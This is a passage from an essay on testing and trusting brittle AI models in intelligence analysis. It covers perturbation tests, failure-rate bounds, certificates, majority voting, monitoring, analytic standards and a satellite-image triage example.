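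Miao and colleagues interpret a low m-value as a sign of selective reporting, which is plausible, but an unusual analysis can also be the best one. If most agents overlook a flaw in the data and one expert corrects it, the expert's analysis gets the low m-value. The m-value also depends on which agents and personas generated the collection of analyses, and any habit they share counts as normal.

Agents have made such reporting affordable. Miao and colleagues' collection cost about $100. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applied the idea to more than 300 finance papers, but with only one run per paper, so it does not show how much the list of choices would change on a second run.

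A more precise request can reduce the spread of agents' estimates. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human red-card team and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around the team's own, so the details the team had left out made little difference. Bertran and colleagues also want researchers to publish their exact prompts along with their data and code. Without the prompt, a reader can't tell whether an agent had neutral instructions or was told to find support for a hypothesis.

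### Testing an agent on data with no answer

A full curve can be too much for a reader to take in, so Rewolinski and colleagues suggest two simpler checks on a positive conclusion. Both involve running the agent many times, each time with one of the harmless changes described above.

The Yes check asks whether the agent's average score is reliably above 50. The Overlap check asks whether the agent responds to the data at all. The researchers shuffle every column separately, which destroys any relationship between them, and run the agent again. They then measure how much the two sets of scores overlap:

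overlap = ∫ min( f_real(x), f_shuffled(x) ) dx,

where each f is the smoothed distribution of scores. This equals 1 minus the total variation distance defined earlier. It is 0 if the agent never gives similar scores to real and shuffled data, and 1 if it scores them identically. The researchers set the limit at 0.2. The table shows five of their 11 datasets.

| Question | Mean score, real data | Mean score, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
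|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned players get more red cards? | 64.3 | 23.2 | 0.05 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do smaller classes go with better results? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do age and culture affect whether children copy others? | 34.5 | 31.9 | 0.84 | Neither |

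Six of the 11 datasets failed at least one check, yet a single run could have produced a yes on any of them. On five of the six, though, the agent's average answer was no, so only a user who stopped after an unlucky run would have been misled.

Shuffling the data exposed some clear errors. On a question about whether having children makes affairs less likely, the agent once gave a score of 80 after its own tests had returned p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of an effect. A second agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how often a repeat would give a higher score. These estimates could not replace the checks, because their correlation with the actual frequency was only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

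For eight of the datasets, five to ten runs nearly always gave the same classification as 100 runs. The mortgage question needed about 100 because its average score was close to 50. An analyst can't know beforehand how many runs a question will need, so it makes sense to keep adding runs until the classification stops changing.

Both checks can miss an error that every run makes. Suppose darker-skinned players more often play in defence, and defenders get more red cards whatever their skin colour. An agent that ignores playing position would find a link between skin colour and red cards in every run on the real data and in none on the shuffled data. It would pass both checks, even though the link comes from playing position.

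## What tests and guarantees can establish

When a model passes a test or any other check, the result is evidence only against the failures that the check could have revealed. The two checks on the agent's analysis had the same limit.

### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test compares a model's answers before and after changes to the input that should not affect them. The evaluator takes real inputs with known correct answers, alters the inputs, checks that the same answers are still correct, and runs the model on the original and altered versions.

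The changes used in testing should match those that inputs undergo in use. The convoy agency could trace a few hundred messages from the field offices to the filter and note how often line breaks, forwarding headers or scanning errors appear. It would then make the same changes to its test messages at the same rates, combining those that occur together. A standard catalogue of edits is a useful supplement because it may include changes the agency hasn't seen yet.

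The documents should also be the agency's own, because a model may be robust to rewording on one kind of material but not on another. Romanou and colleagues found that the prompt accounted for more than half of the variance on two of their multiple-choice question sets, while question difficulty mattered more on the other four.

If ordinary changes cause too few failures to study, engineers can accelerate the test. Pan and colleagues describe doing this by running many more tasks, corrupting the inputs more heavily, or making the surroundings harsher, for example by having tools fail. An accelerated test shows how a model breaks and whether anyone notices, but its failure rate does not estimate the rate in normal use. Brittlebench's very heavy typing errors are best read as an accelerated test.

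The evaluator also has to rerun the unchanged prompts to measure how much the results vary by chance. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models that grade other models' answers. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Five runs of one prompt scored 0.89 when token choice was almost free of randomness. Five wordings of the same grading task scored much lower (the paper gives averages of 0.40 and 0.24 in different places). With more randomness, at a temperature of 0.7, repeats of a single prompt scored only 0.39. An evaluator who skipped the reruns at that temperature could have mistaken this noise for an effect of wording.

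Variation between repeats of the same prompt can also hide a model's sensitivity to rewording. *JudgeSense* (2026) separated the two effects and found that rewording lowered agreement on all four of its tasks. When repeats agreed poorly, the measured effect of rewording shrank towards zero.

Results should include worst-case accuracy and the item-flip rate as well as mean accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 documents right, and each of five edits makes four of those answers wrong and corrects four others. Mean accuracy stays at 90%, although every edit flips eight items. Worst-case accuracy, the share of documents the model gets right in the original and all five edited versions, is 86% if every edit affects the same four correct answers and 70% if each affects a different four.

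### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the model passes every trial. If it fails with probability p on each one, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1.0%. The true rate could be higher, but a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

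| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate (%) | Chance that a model with a 0.5% failure rate passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 | 86 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 61 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The last column shows that a test allowing no failures can reject a model that meets the bound. A model that fails once in 200 uses has half the failure rate that the 1% bound allows, yet it would fail the 300-trial test 78% of the time. The evaluator could allow one failure, but would then need about 475 trials to establish the same bound.

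Testers can easily overcount independent trials. Ten edits to each of 30 documents make 300 runs, but if a document that survives one edit tends to survive them all, those runs may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which give a bound of 9.5%. Using a new document for every trial avoids this problem.

The bound also applies only to the mix of changes in the trials. If 2% of messages have a defect that the trials left out, the model could fail on all of them, and its overall failure rate could be nearly 3%. The bound also doesn't apply when an opponent searches for changes that make the model fail.

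### A stated operating envelope

A test result holds only for certain conditions, so someone has to write those conditions down. For automated vehicles, engineers do this in an operational design domain, which lists the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites ISO 34503, an international standard for writing one, and work that extends the idea to aviation. The standard sorts conditions into scenery (such as the type of road), environment (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). A developer might restrict a car to motorways in daylight with no more than light rain, and have it hand over to the driver or stop outside those conditions.

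Pan and colleagues hold that any claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, documented evidence, and an envelope of conditions within which the claim applies. For an AI system, the envelope covers the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools the system relies on, and the drift and attacks it should withstand. They recommend setting all this out in a written "reliability case" that also lists the events that call for new tests. The evidence is no longer valid once the model, the document collection or the tools change.

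The range of conditions in which a model should work is harder to specify for text than for driving. A car can measure rain, and one that copes with a dry road and with moderate rain will probably cope with drizzle. Few properties of documents vary along a scale like this. An agency can check a message's source, language, length and file type, but it can't easily measure sarcasm, ambiguity or how unfamiliar the subject is. Success on two similar documents is also weaker evidence about a third than it would be for road conditions, because changing one letter can reverse a document's meaning.

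Even for conditions that software can check, the number of combinations grows quickly. Six sources, four types of document and three ranges of length make 72 combinations. Bounding the failure rate at 1% for each combination would take 21,600 trials without a failure. If the agency spreads 300 trials in total evenly, each combination gets about four, and four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. Pan and colleagues point to experimental designs that spread trials efficiently over many interacting factors. These designs take much less work, but conclusions about untested combinations then assume that they behave like similar combinations that were tested.

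A workable envelope for text therefore mostly describes where documents come from and how they reach the model. For example, it might cover English messages of up to 1,000 words, from six named offices, on version 3 of the reporting form, with a fixed model version, prompt and harness. Software can check each of these conditions and send any message that fails one to a person. This would catch the redesigned form in the convoy example, but not a new local word for an ambush from an office that still uses the old form.

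### Mathematical certificates

A perturbation test tries a sample of the possible changes, whereas a certificate covers every change within some distance of an input. One method that works for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies and output the most common label.
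3. Estimate the probability of that label, p_A, and of the runner-up, p_B.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the output. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, and Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32.

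The formula works because moving an image by a distance d moves its cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by d/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by the same amount. In the example, a move of 0.32 is 1.28 standard deviations, which at worst brings both labels to 50%, so any shorter move leaves the first label ahead.

The user has to estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, which takes a lot of computing. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the user can be 99.9% confident that p_A is above 0.993, which allows a radius of 0.62 at this noise level. With 100,000 copies, the number Cohen and colleagues used for each image, the largest possible radius rises only to 0.95. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image's detail. With σ = 0.25, their classifier labelled about 67% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and 49% were both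 correctly labelled and certified to a radius of 0.5.

These distances are small compared with the shift a new sensor can cause. In a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.32 allows a uniform change of 0.0032 per pixel, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. The new camera in the earlier example brightened every pixel by 0.01, which moves the image by a distance of 1.0, about three times the radius. The classifier may still label the brighter image correctly, but the certificate no longer guarantees it.

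Paraphrases pose a different problem because there is no natural distance of this kind between two sentences. Researchers have adapted smoothing to text by randomly swapping words for listed synonyms, but the certificates cover only a limited number of swaps, not a rewritten sentence. Counting changed letters would not help, because a radius wide enough for most paraphrases would also cover the change from "not under attack" to "now under attack".

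A certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable. A wrong label can have a large certified radius, and a classifier that always answers "dog" is stable on every input. Conformal prediction does provide a guarantee about correctness, but only while new cases resemble those used for calibration.

### Asking several times and taking the majority

Smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. Users of language models often do something similar by asking the same question several times and keeping the most common answer, a method that researchers call self-consistency. With two possible labels and five independent votes, each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

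10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

Majority voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, whether or not it is correct. With five votes, accuracy rises to about 68% on an item that the model gets right 60% of the time, and falls to about 32% on one that it gets right 40% of the time. If a set contains equal numbers of both, average accuracy stays at 50%, but the answers become more consistent. Two separate runs disagree on 48% of these items with single answers, on 43% with five votes each and on 26% with 25.

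*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how voting over 64 answers affected two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively. On the worst question, the first model lost 47 percentage points. The averages still rose because a few questions gained even more.

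These were weak models on hard questions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that voting helped on easy questions and was neutral or harmful on hard ones. Agreement between runs can also indicate accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini was right 55% of the time on science questions, but its consensus answer was right 83% of the time in the fifth of cases with the most agreement. In Bahuguna's tests, the consensus in the corresponding band was right only 52.5% of the time for one model and 28.6% for the other, so an analyst can't assume that agreement means accuracy without checking it on labelled examples.

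The calculation for five votes assumes independence, which runs of one model lack. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes N attempts are worth when their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If the correlation ρ between attempts is 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts counts as more than 3.3. In the paper's tests on competition mathematics, giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, did not reduce the correlation.

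Step-by-step reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models on five sets of questions with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched rose in all ten comparisons, including from 30% to 49% for the larger model on one mathematics set. Agreement among reasoning runs is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears. But the models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, and on that mathematics set, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors with reasoning on or off. Althoubi detected no further benefit from weighting the votes by confidence in any of 280 combinations of method, model and question set.

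Different models often share mistakes too, which limits the value of polling them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may grow as models improve.

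Money is often better spent on a stronger model than on correcting a weaker one's answers. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open-weight models 150 competition mathematics problems and took a majority vote over 16 answers to each. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among them could not have fixed most of the errors. Letting a stronger model overrule a weaker one's vote did no better than using the stronger model alone, even with half as many answers. Running code helped more. The models wrote eight programs per problem, and when at least six gave the same answer and it differed from the vote, switching to it corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Few labelling tasks allow this check, because a program cannot calculate, for example, whether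 a message describes a threat.

Voting is most useful for smoothing out differences in wording. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 equivalent prompts for sorting 500 questions into six types. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt, and two prompts gave the same label 71% of the time on average. Agreement rose to about 95% when Liu compared majority votes from groups of ten prompts. Two groups of ten drawn from only 20 prompts are likely to overlap, which would inflate the 95% figure, but agreement had already reached almost 90% with groups of five. Liu also warns that voting can reinforce a consistent error.

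Running ten prompts costs ten times as much as running one. Subasic and colleagues report that, for grading tasks, selectively combining five prompts kept 86% of the gain in robustness at about twice the cost of a single prompt, instead of five times.

### Monitoring after deployment

Tests before deployment cannot cover changes that happen later. Monitoring can look for these changes by checking the model's inputs or its accuracy. Input checks can raise an alarm within hours, but they miss some harmful changes and flag many harmless ones. Accuracy checks measure directly whether the model still performs well, but they need people to label new cases.

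Suppose the agency draws 50 messages at random each week, has people label them, and raises an alarm if the model got nine or more wrong. At the model's usual accuracy of 92%, a false alarm occurs about once in 60 weeks. If broken lines cut accuracy to 82%, each week's sample has a 56% chance of triggering the alarm, so detection takes nearly two weeks on average. If the labels arrive two weeks late and the agency processes 1,000 messages a week, the model will have mislabelled almost 400 extra messages by the time the alarm is raised. A fall to 88% would take about seven weeks to detect, plus the two weeks for labelling. This scheme requires 2,600 human labels a year. The sample also has to include messages that the filter rejected, or the agency won't find the relevant ones it rejected by mistake.

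Error counts also need a denominator, such as miles driven or messages checked. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo had the most, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had only 58, but its rate was 0.593 per 1,000 miles. An agency that counts errors at its field offices without counting the messages it checked could similarly mistake an office with a low error rate for the worst one.

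Failures also tend to cluster, which makes trends look more certain than they are. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month. The usual calculation puts that decline 1.9 standard errors from zero, close to significance. When Pan and colleagues allowed for the uneven spread of events, the figure dropped to 1.3, and they advise continued monitoring rather than a claim of progress. Labelling errors can cluster in the same way, as when one redesigned form causes errors in every message from an office.

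The California records also omit dangerous moments when nobody took over from the car. User complaints have the same gap because they include only the errors that someone noticed. Checking a random sample of messages can find errors that users missed.

Evidence on how much monitoring reduces failures is limited, particularly for agents. According to Pan and colleagues, most recent studies of agent failures are preprints that use simulated tasks or invented faults. No public collection yet records agents' failures in real use together with the number of tasks attempted and the versions running. Without such records, nobody can calculate a failure rate or show that a repair lowered it.

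An alarm also leads to more testing. Rabanser and colleagues call for repeated evaluation over time, because an agent's surroundings can drift from the conditions of its original test. If the agency responds to an alarm by retraining the filter or rewriting the prompt, it has a new configuration, and the 300 trials that the old one passed do not count towards the new one.

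## Whether a brittle model is fit for analytic work

No test rules out brittleness entirely, so an agency has to decide whether to use a model that may still be brittle. The case against using one runs as follows:

1. An analytic finding has to hold up when someone redoes the work under equally reasonable conditions.
2. Model outputs often change under such conditions.
3. An analyst looking at one output can't tell whether it is one of those that would have changed.
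4. Checking every output by hand takes away the benefit of using the model.
5. Analysts should therefore not rest their conclusions on a model's outputs.

Each of the first four statements is true of only some uses. All four are true at once mainly when a model makes the final judgement, or when analysts draw a conclusion from what a filter did not find.

### What the standards require

McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces the American standards to a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and the reform law that followed in 2004. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) lists nine standards of tradecraft, and none of them says that a second team must be able to get the same result. These four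 come closest:

- A report should identify the sources and methods behind its judgements and describe what affects the quality of the sources, including possible deception.
- It should explain how uncertain its major judgements are and why.
- It should say whether a judgement differs from earlier ones, and make clear what new information or different reasoning led to it.
- Its judgements should be as accurate as the available information allows.

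The main argument against using a brittle model for analytic work is that analysts must explain changes in their judgements. Suppose an agency reports in May that an attack is unlikely and in June that it is likely, and the only difference is that a supplier has updated the model. The analyst has no new information or reasoning to cite, so an honest explanation would undermine the judgement.

The same directive is also a reason not to demand too much of a model. It requires analysis to arrive in time for someone to act on it, and it directs analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An imperfect tool that helps an analyst reach a sound judgement in time may serve those aims better than no tool.

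The standards therefore support a weaker first premise, which is that a finding needs grounds another analyst can inspect and should not change without a reason the analyst can state. McMahon, a senior US government intelligence analyst writing in a personal capacity, reads the standards similarly. By "replicability" he means that a tool cites its source documents so that an analyst can recreate the finding from them. He also wants a tool's assumptions to stay consistent through a project unless there is new information. Two runs with different wording could both meet these requirements.

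ODNI's separate directive on AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), keeps staff accountable for any analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to challenge or reject what it produces. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy prevents it. They must also test for "unexpected performance shifts", continuously or at intervals they choose. The policy section sets no maximum error rate or repeatability test, and it lets agencies waive minimum risk-management practices if they report the waiver.

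Another ODNI standard, signed in December 2024, covers how to cite open-source material and AI-powered services, Federal News Network reported. A citation identifies the tool an analyst used, but it doesn't show whether the tool would give the same answer again.

### Human analysts are inconsistent too

People would fail a strict test of repeatability. The studies described earlier found that human research teams often reach different results from the same data. Those studies compare different people, so they don't show how often one person would contradict their own earlier judgement.

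The likelihood scale in Directive 203 allows for some of this variation. "Likely" covers probabilities from 55% to 80%, so two analysts can use the same word for estimates 25 points apart. However, they have to use different words for estimates of 54% and 56%.

A rule against inconsistent sources would therefore exclude analysts as well as models. A model could instead be required only to do as well as a person. The RAND study *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021) argues that this test, though it may seem fairer, applies more narrowly than it appears to. Much of the material that agencies collect would go unread without a model, so there is no human performance to match. Where the test does apply, it sets only a minimum and doesn't show how much a system would add or where to use it.

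Inconsistency does more damage in a model than in an analyst because one model handles all the documents. Suppose ten analysts each label a tenth of the messages and normally miss 10% of attacks. If one of them starts missing 30%, the overall miss rate rises to 12%. If a single model labels everything and starts missing 30%, the overall rate rises to 30%. Analysts with the same training share some habits, but a new heading on a form is unlikely to change how all ten of them label messages.

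One advantage of a model over an analyst is that its inconsistency is easier to measure. An agency can run the same 200 messages through a model overnight with five wordings of the prompt, while an analyst who relabels 200 messages may remember the first attempt. An agency that has measured neither the model's inconsistency nor the analyst's has little basis for preferring one to the other.

### Steadier models and less careful readers

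The claim that small changes in conditions often change a model's outputs is weaker than it was a few years ago, because newer models are less sensitive to wording. But typing errors still lower their scores, and individual answers can change even when the average score stays steady. The claim therefore needs to be backed by a measured rate of change for the task at hand.

Better models can also make readers less careful. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) cites Zerilli and colleagues' argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. For example, if an old model gets 10% of its labels wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, 2% of all labels are still wrong after review. If a new model gets only 4% wrong, but reviewers trust it more and catch only 30% of the errors, 2.8% are still wrong.

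These numbers are invented, and the effect depends on how much less attentive reviewers become. With an error rate of 4%, the new model is worse overall only if reviewers catch fewer than half of its errors. Such a drop in attention is plausible, since Pfaff points to many examples of people trusting generally reliable systems that they know sometimes fail. An agency could measure the drop by adding known errors to the reviewers' queue.

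### Outputs that are cheap to check

An analyst usually can't spot a failure in the case at hand. Some models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones quite well, but it can become less reliable when conditions change. A model can still be useful when an analyst has to check its answers, because checking an answer can take far less time than finding it.

Suppose a model searches 1,000 reports for mentions of a militia commander and returns 20 passages with page references. Reading every report at four minutes each would take an analyst about 67 hours, while looking up the 20 passages at a minute each would take 20 minutes. Once the analyst has read a passage that names the commander, the model's brittleness no longer matters to that finding, because the passage itself is the evidence.

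The check covers only what the model returned. To show that no other report mentions the commander, someone would have to read the remaining reports or search them by a different method, which takes much more work than confirming a mention the model found.

How a tool presents its answer also affects how easily an analyst can check it. McMahon imagines a surveillance team that watches a suspect run red lights, drive the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the roadside. If the tool quotes those details, an analyst can decide in seconds whether "drove evasively" is a fair description. If it outputs only "drove evasively", the analyst can't see how much of the phrase comes from the team's report, or whether another run would have produced "drove carelessly".

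A reviewer can also be unaware of missing input. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Suitor, an engineer at the AI supplier Legion Intelligence, notes that an analyst who pastes only the body of a report into an AI system knows what was left out, but the person who reviews the result does not. Suitor has a commercial interest in systems that record what was left out, but the problem is real whichever product an agency buys.

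### A triage example

Triage means sorting a large collection so that people examine the most promising part of it. Ish and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this process. They count a false alarm as wasted analyst time, but they found no defensible way to quantify the loss from a missed item. Their model therefore predicts how many useful items analysts will miss for a given amount of review time.

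Suppose an agency receives 10,000 satellite images, of which 100 show missile launchers. Analysts have time to examine 500, so the filter passes on the 500 it scores highest. This is consistent with Ish and colleagues' finding that a filter should usually mark exactly as many items as analysts can review. The filter finds 95% of the launcher images with the familiar sensor and 70% after the sensor changes.

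| | Familiar sensor | New sensor | 500 images chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher images found | 95 | 70 | 5 |
| Launcher images missed | 5 | 30 | 95 |
| Launcher images among those examined (%) | 19 | 14 | 1 |
| Images the filter sorts correctly (%) | 95.9 | 95.4 | – |

The last row shows why the choice of measure matters. Misses rise sixfold, but accuracy falls by only half a point, because launchers are rare and most of the errors are false alarms. A filter that discarded every image would miss every launcher and still be 99% accurate. Ish and colleagues also give an example in which the less accurate of two systems is more useful.

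The third column is the best argument for keeping the filter. Even with the new sensor, the filter finds 14 times as many launcher images as a random selection would. If the agency can examine only 500 images, switching the filter off because it is brittle would make the analysis much worse.

The agency may not notice the change, however. Analysts still receive 500 images, and a fall in finds from 95 to 70 could also mean that the enemy has moved some launchers away. Checking a sample of the discarded images helps less than one might expect. Among 9,500 discards with 30 misses, a random 300 will contain on average

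300 × 30 / 9,500 ≈ 0.95,

or about one. There is a 38% chance that they contain none. Finding one doesn't settle the matter either, since with the familiar sensor the same check would find at least one miss about 15% of the time. Analysts would need to examine about 900 discards to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 30.

Testing the filter on images known to show launchers is far more efficient. With 30 such images from the new sensor, the filter would miss about nine on average, compared with one or two if its detection rate were still 95%. An alarm set at five or more misses would detect the drop 97% of the time and go off wrongly less than 2% of the time. But in the first weeks after a sensor change, the agency may not have 30 such images. It can't use the launchers the filter has found, because those are the ones the filter can detect.

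The filter supports some conclusions better than others. "At least 70 of these images show launchers" is safe, because a person has looked at each one. "Activity fell by a quarter" is not safe, and "there are no launchers in the northern district" can be even less so. If three images show launchers there and the filter misses each independently, the chance that it misses all three is about 1 in 8,000 with the familiar sensor and 1 in 37 with the new one. If the three launchers stand under the same trees, the misses are not independent, and the chance of missing all three with the new sensor could approach 30%.

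### An opponent who chooses the conditions

Relying on a triage filter that works well on average is reasonable when the weather or a supplier changes the conditions, since those changes aren't meant to hide anything. The average is a poor guide when an opponent learns what the filter misses, because the opponent can then make sure that nearly everything reaching the filter is of that kind.

Suppose the filter finds 98% of launchers in ordinary settings but only 10% of those under one pattern of netting. If 3% of the launchers in the test images happened to have that netting, the test would report

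0.97 × 98% + 0.03 × 10% ≈ 95%.

If an opponent puts the same netting over every launcher, the filter's detection rate falls from 95% to 10%, and it misses 90 of the 100 images. The 95% rate was a correct average for a mix of conditions that no longer exists. A larger test drawn from that mix would only have estimated the average more precisely.

People can be deceived too, and armies developed camouflage to fool human observers. But an opponent who can get a copy of a model, or a closely related one, has an extra advantage because they can test thousands of patterns in private before using one. Directive 203 already calls for analysts to consider possible deception when they describe their sources. Analysts can do the same for a filter by asking who would gain from knowing its weaknesses and whether that party could have found them.

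A partial defence is to spend some review time on images the filter discarded. If analysts spent 50 of their 500 examinations on random discards, they would find about five of the netted launcher images over ten batches. In normal conditions they would usually find none. The method is slow, but netting designed to defeat the filter can't affect which discards a random draw selects.

### Six tasks compared

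Whether a brittle model is worth using depends on how easily an analyst can check its output and on what happens if nobody catches an error.

| Task | How an analyst can check the output | What an unseen error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Open each cited passage; omissions need a separate search | Relevant evidence stays unread |
| Translation | Have a linguist reread the passages that matter | A speaker appears to say something they did not |
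| Triage | Run known cases through the filter and examine random discards | An area looks quiet because its images went unexamined |
| Labelling | Have people relabel a random sample | Counts and comparisons are biased |
| Estimation | Correct for errors found in the sample, and repeat with other reasonable methods | A wrong figure comes with a narrow margin of error |
| Final judgement | Inspect the evidence and reasoning; the outcome may never be known | A decision-maker acts on it, and no later step can catch it |

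Brittle models are easiest to justify for search, where analysts can rely on the evidence the model finds instead of the model's output. Translation is harder to check, because a proper check takes a linguist nearly as long as translating the passage. A sensible approach is to have the model translate everything roughly and have linguists retranslate whatever ends up in a report. Linguists would still miss an important message if the rough translation made it look too dull to include.

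Analysts don't have to check every item when they use a brittle model for labelling and estimation, because they can correct their estimates with a random sample of human labels. Brittleness therefore doesn't rule out using a model for these tasks, as long as the agency keeps paying for new samples when conditions change.

The argument is strongest for final judgements. Pfaff accepts that reliability tests suit tasks such as identifying enemy vehicles, where someone can in principle verify the answer. He argues that they help much less when a model predicts an enemy's intentions, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a false correlation. He proposes judging the whole team of people and machines by how well it adapts over repeated decisions, and compares the team to a predator that needs to catch only enough prey to survive.

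That comparison suits work with frequent feedback and failures that a unit can survive. It doesn't suit warning of surprise attacks, which are rare and may be disastrous if missed. Pfaff also gives too little weight to a test that can be run without knowing the right answer. If seven of ten equivalent prompts lead a model to call an invasion "likely" and three lead it to call the same invasion "unlikely", its judgement depends on the wording. The test can disqualify such a model, though a model that gives the same judgement all ten times may still be wrong.

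### Reported practice and opinion

Most public evidence of how intelligence agencies use these models comes from officials and the press. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that the US National Security Agency uses AI to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages, so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepted messages. It also describes a CIA platform that summarises open sources and answers analysts' questions about them. Both uses are near the top of the table, among the tasks where someone can go back to the original.

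In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human was involved in writing the report, but does not give its subject or any measure of its quality. Ellis also said that the agency's planned AI assistants "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Whether the report fits that promise depends on how much judgement it contained and who reviewed it.

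Supporters of faster adoption argue mainly that delay is harmful. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist". Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, writes in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the agencies risk becoming obsolete without radical change. These are opinions about strategy, and they could be right even if every model is brittle. The triage example supports them to the extent that a degraded filter was still far better than none, but it doesn't support adopting a filter without a way to notice when it degrades.

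*The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, called generative AI tools "brittle, untested, and untrustworthy". It accepted that they might save time but warned that agencies could become vulnerable by depending on them too much. The leading models have since been through many public tests, so "untested" is no longer a fair description of them in general, but those tests did not use an agency's own documents. The warning about dependence still applies, because suppliers change and retire models on their own schedule.

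*Emergent Intelligence* (2025), published later in the same journal, proposes a far more ambitious change. It would replace the traditional cycle, in which agencies collect information, analyse it and then pass it on, with a system that does all three at once and adapts as it goes. That would save time but remove some of the pauses in which people check the work. If a filter misses launchers in one district and the system responds by pointing its satellites elsewhere, it will collect fewer images of that district, and the lack of launchers in them will seem to confirm the original mistake.
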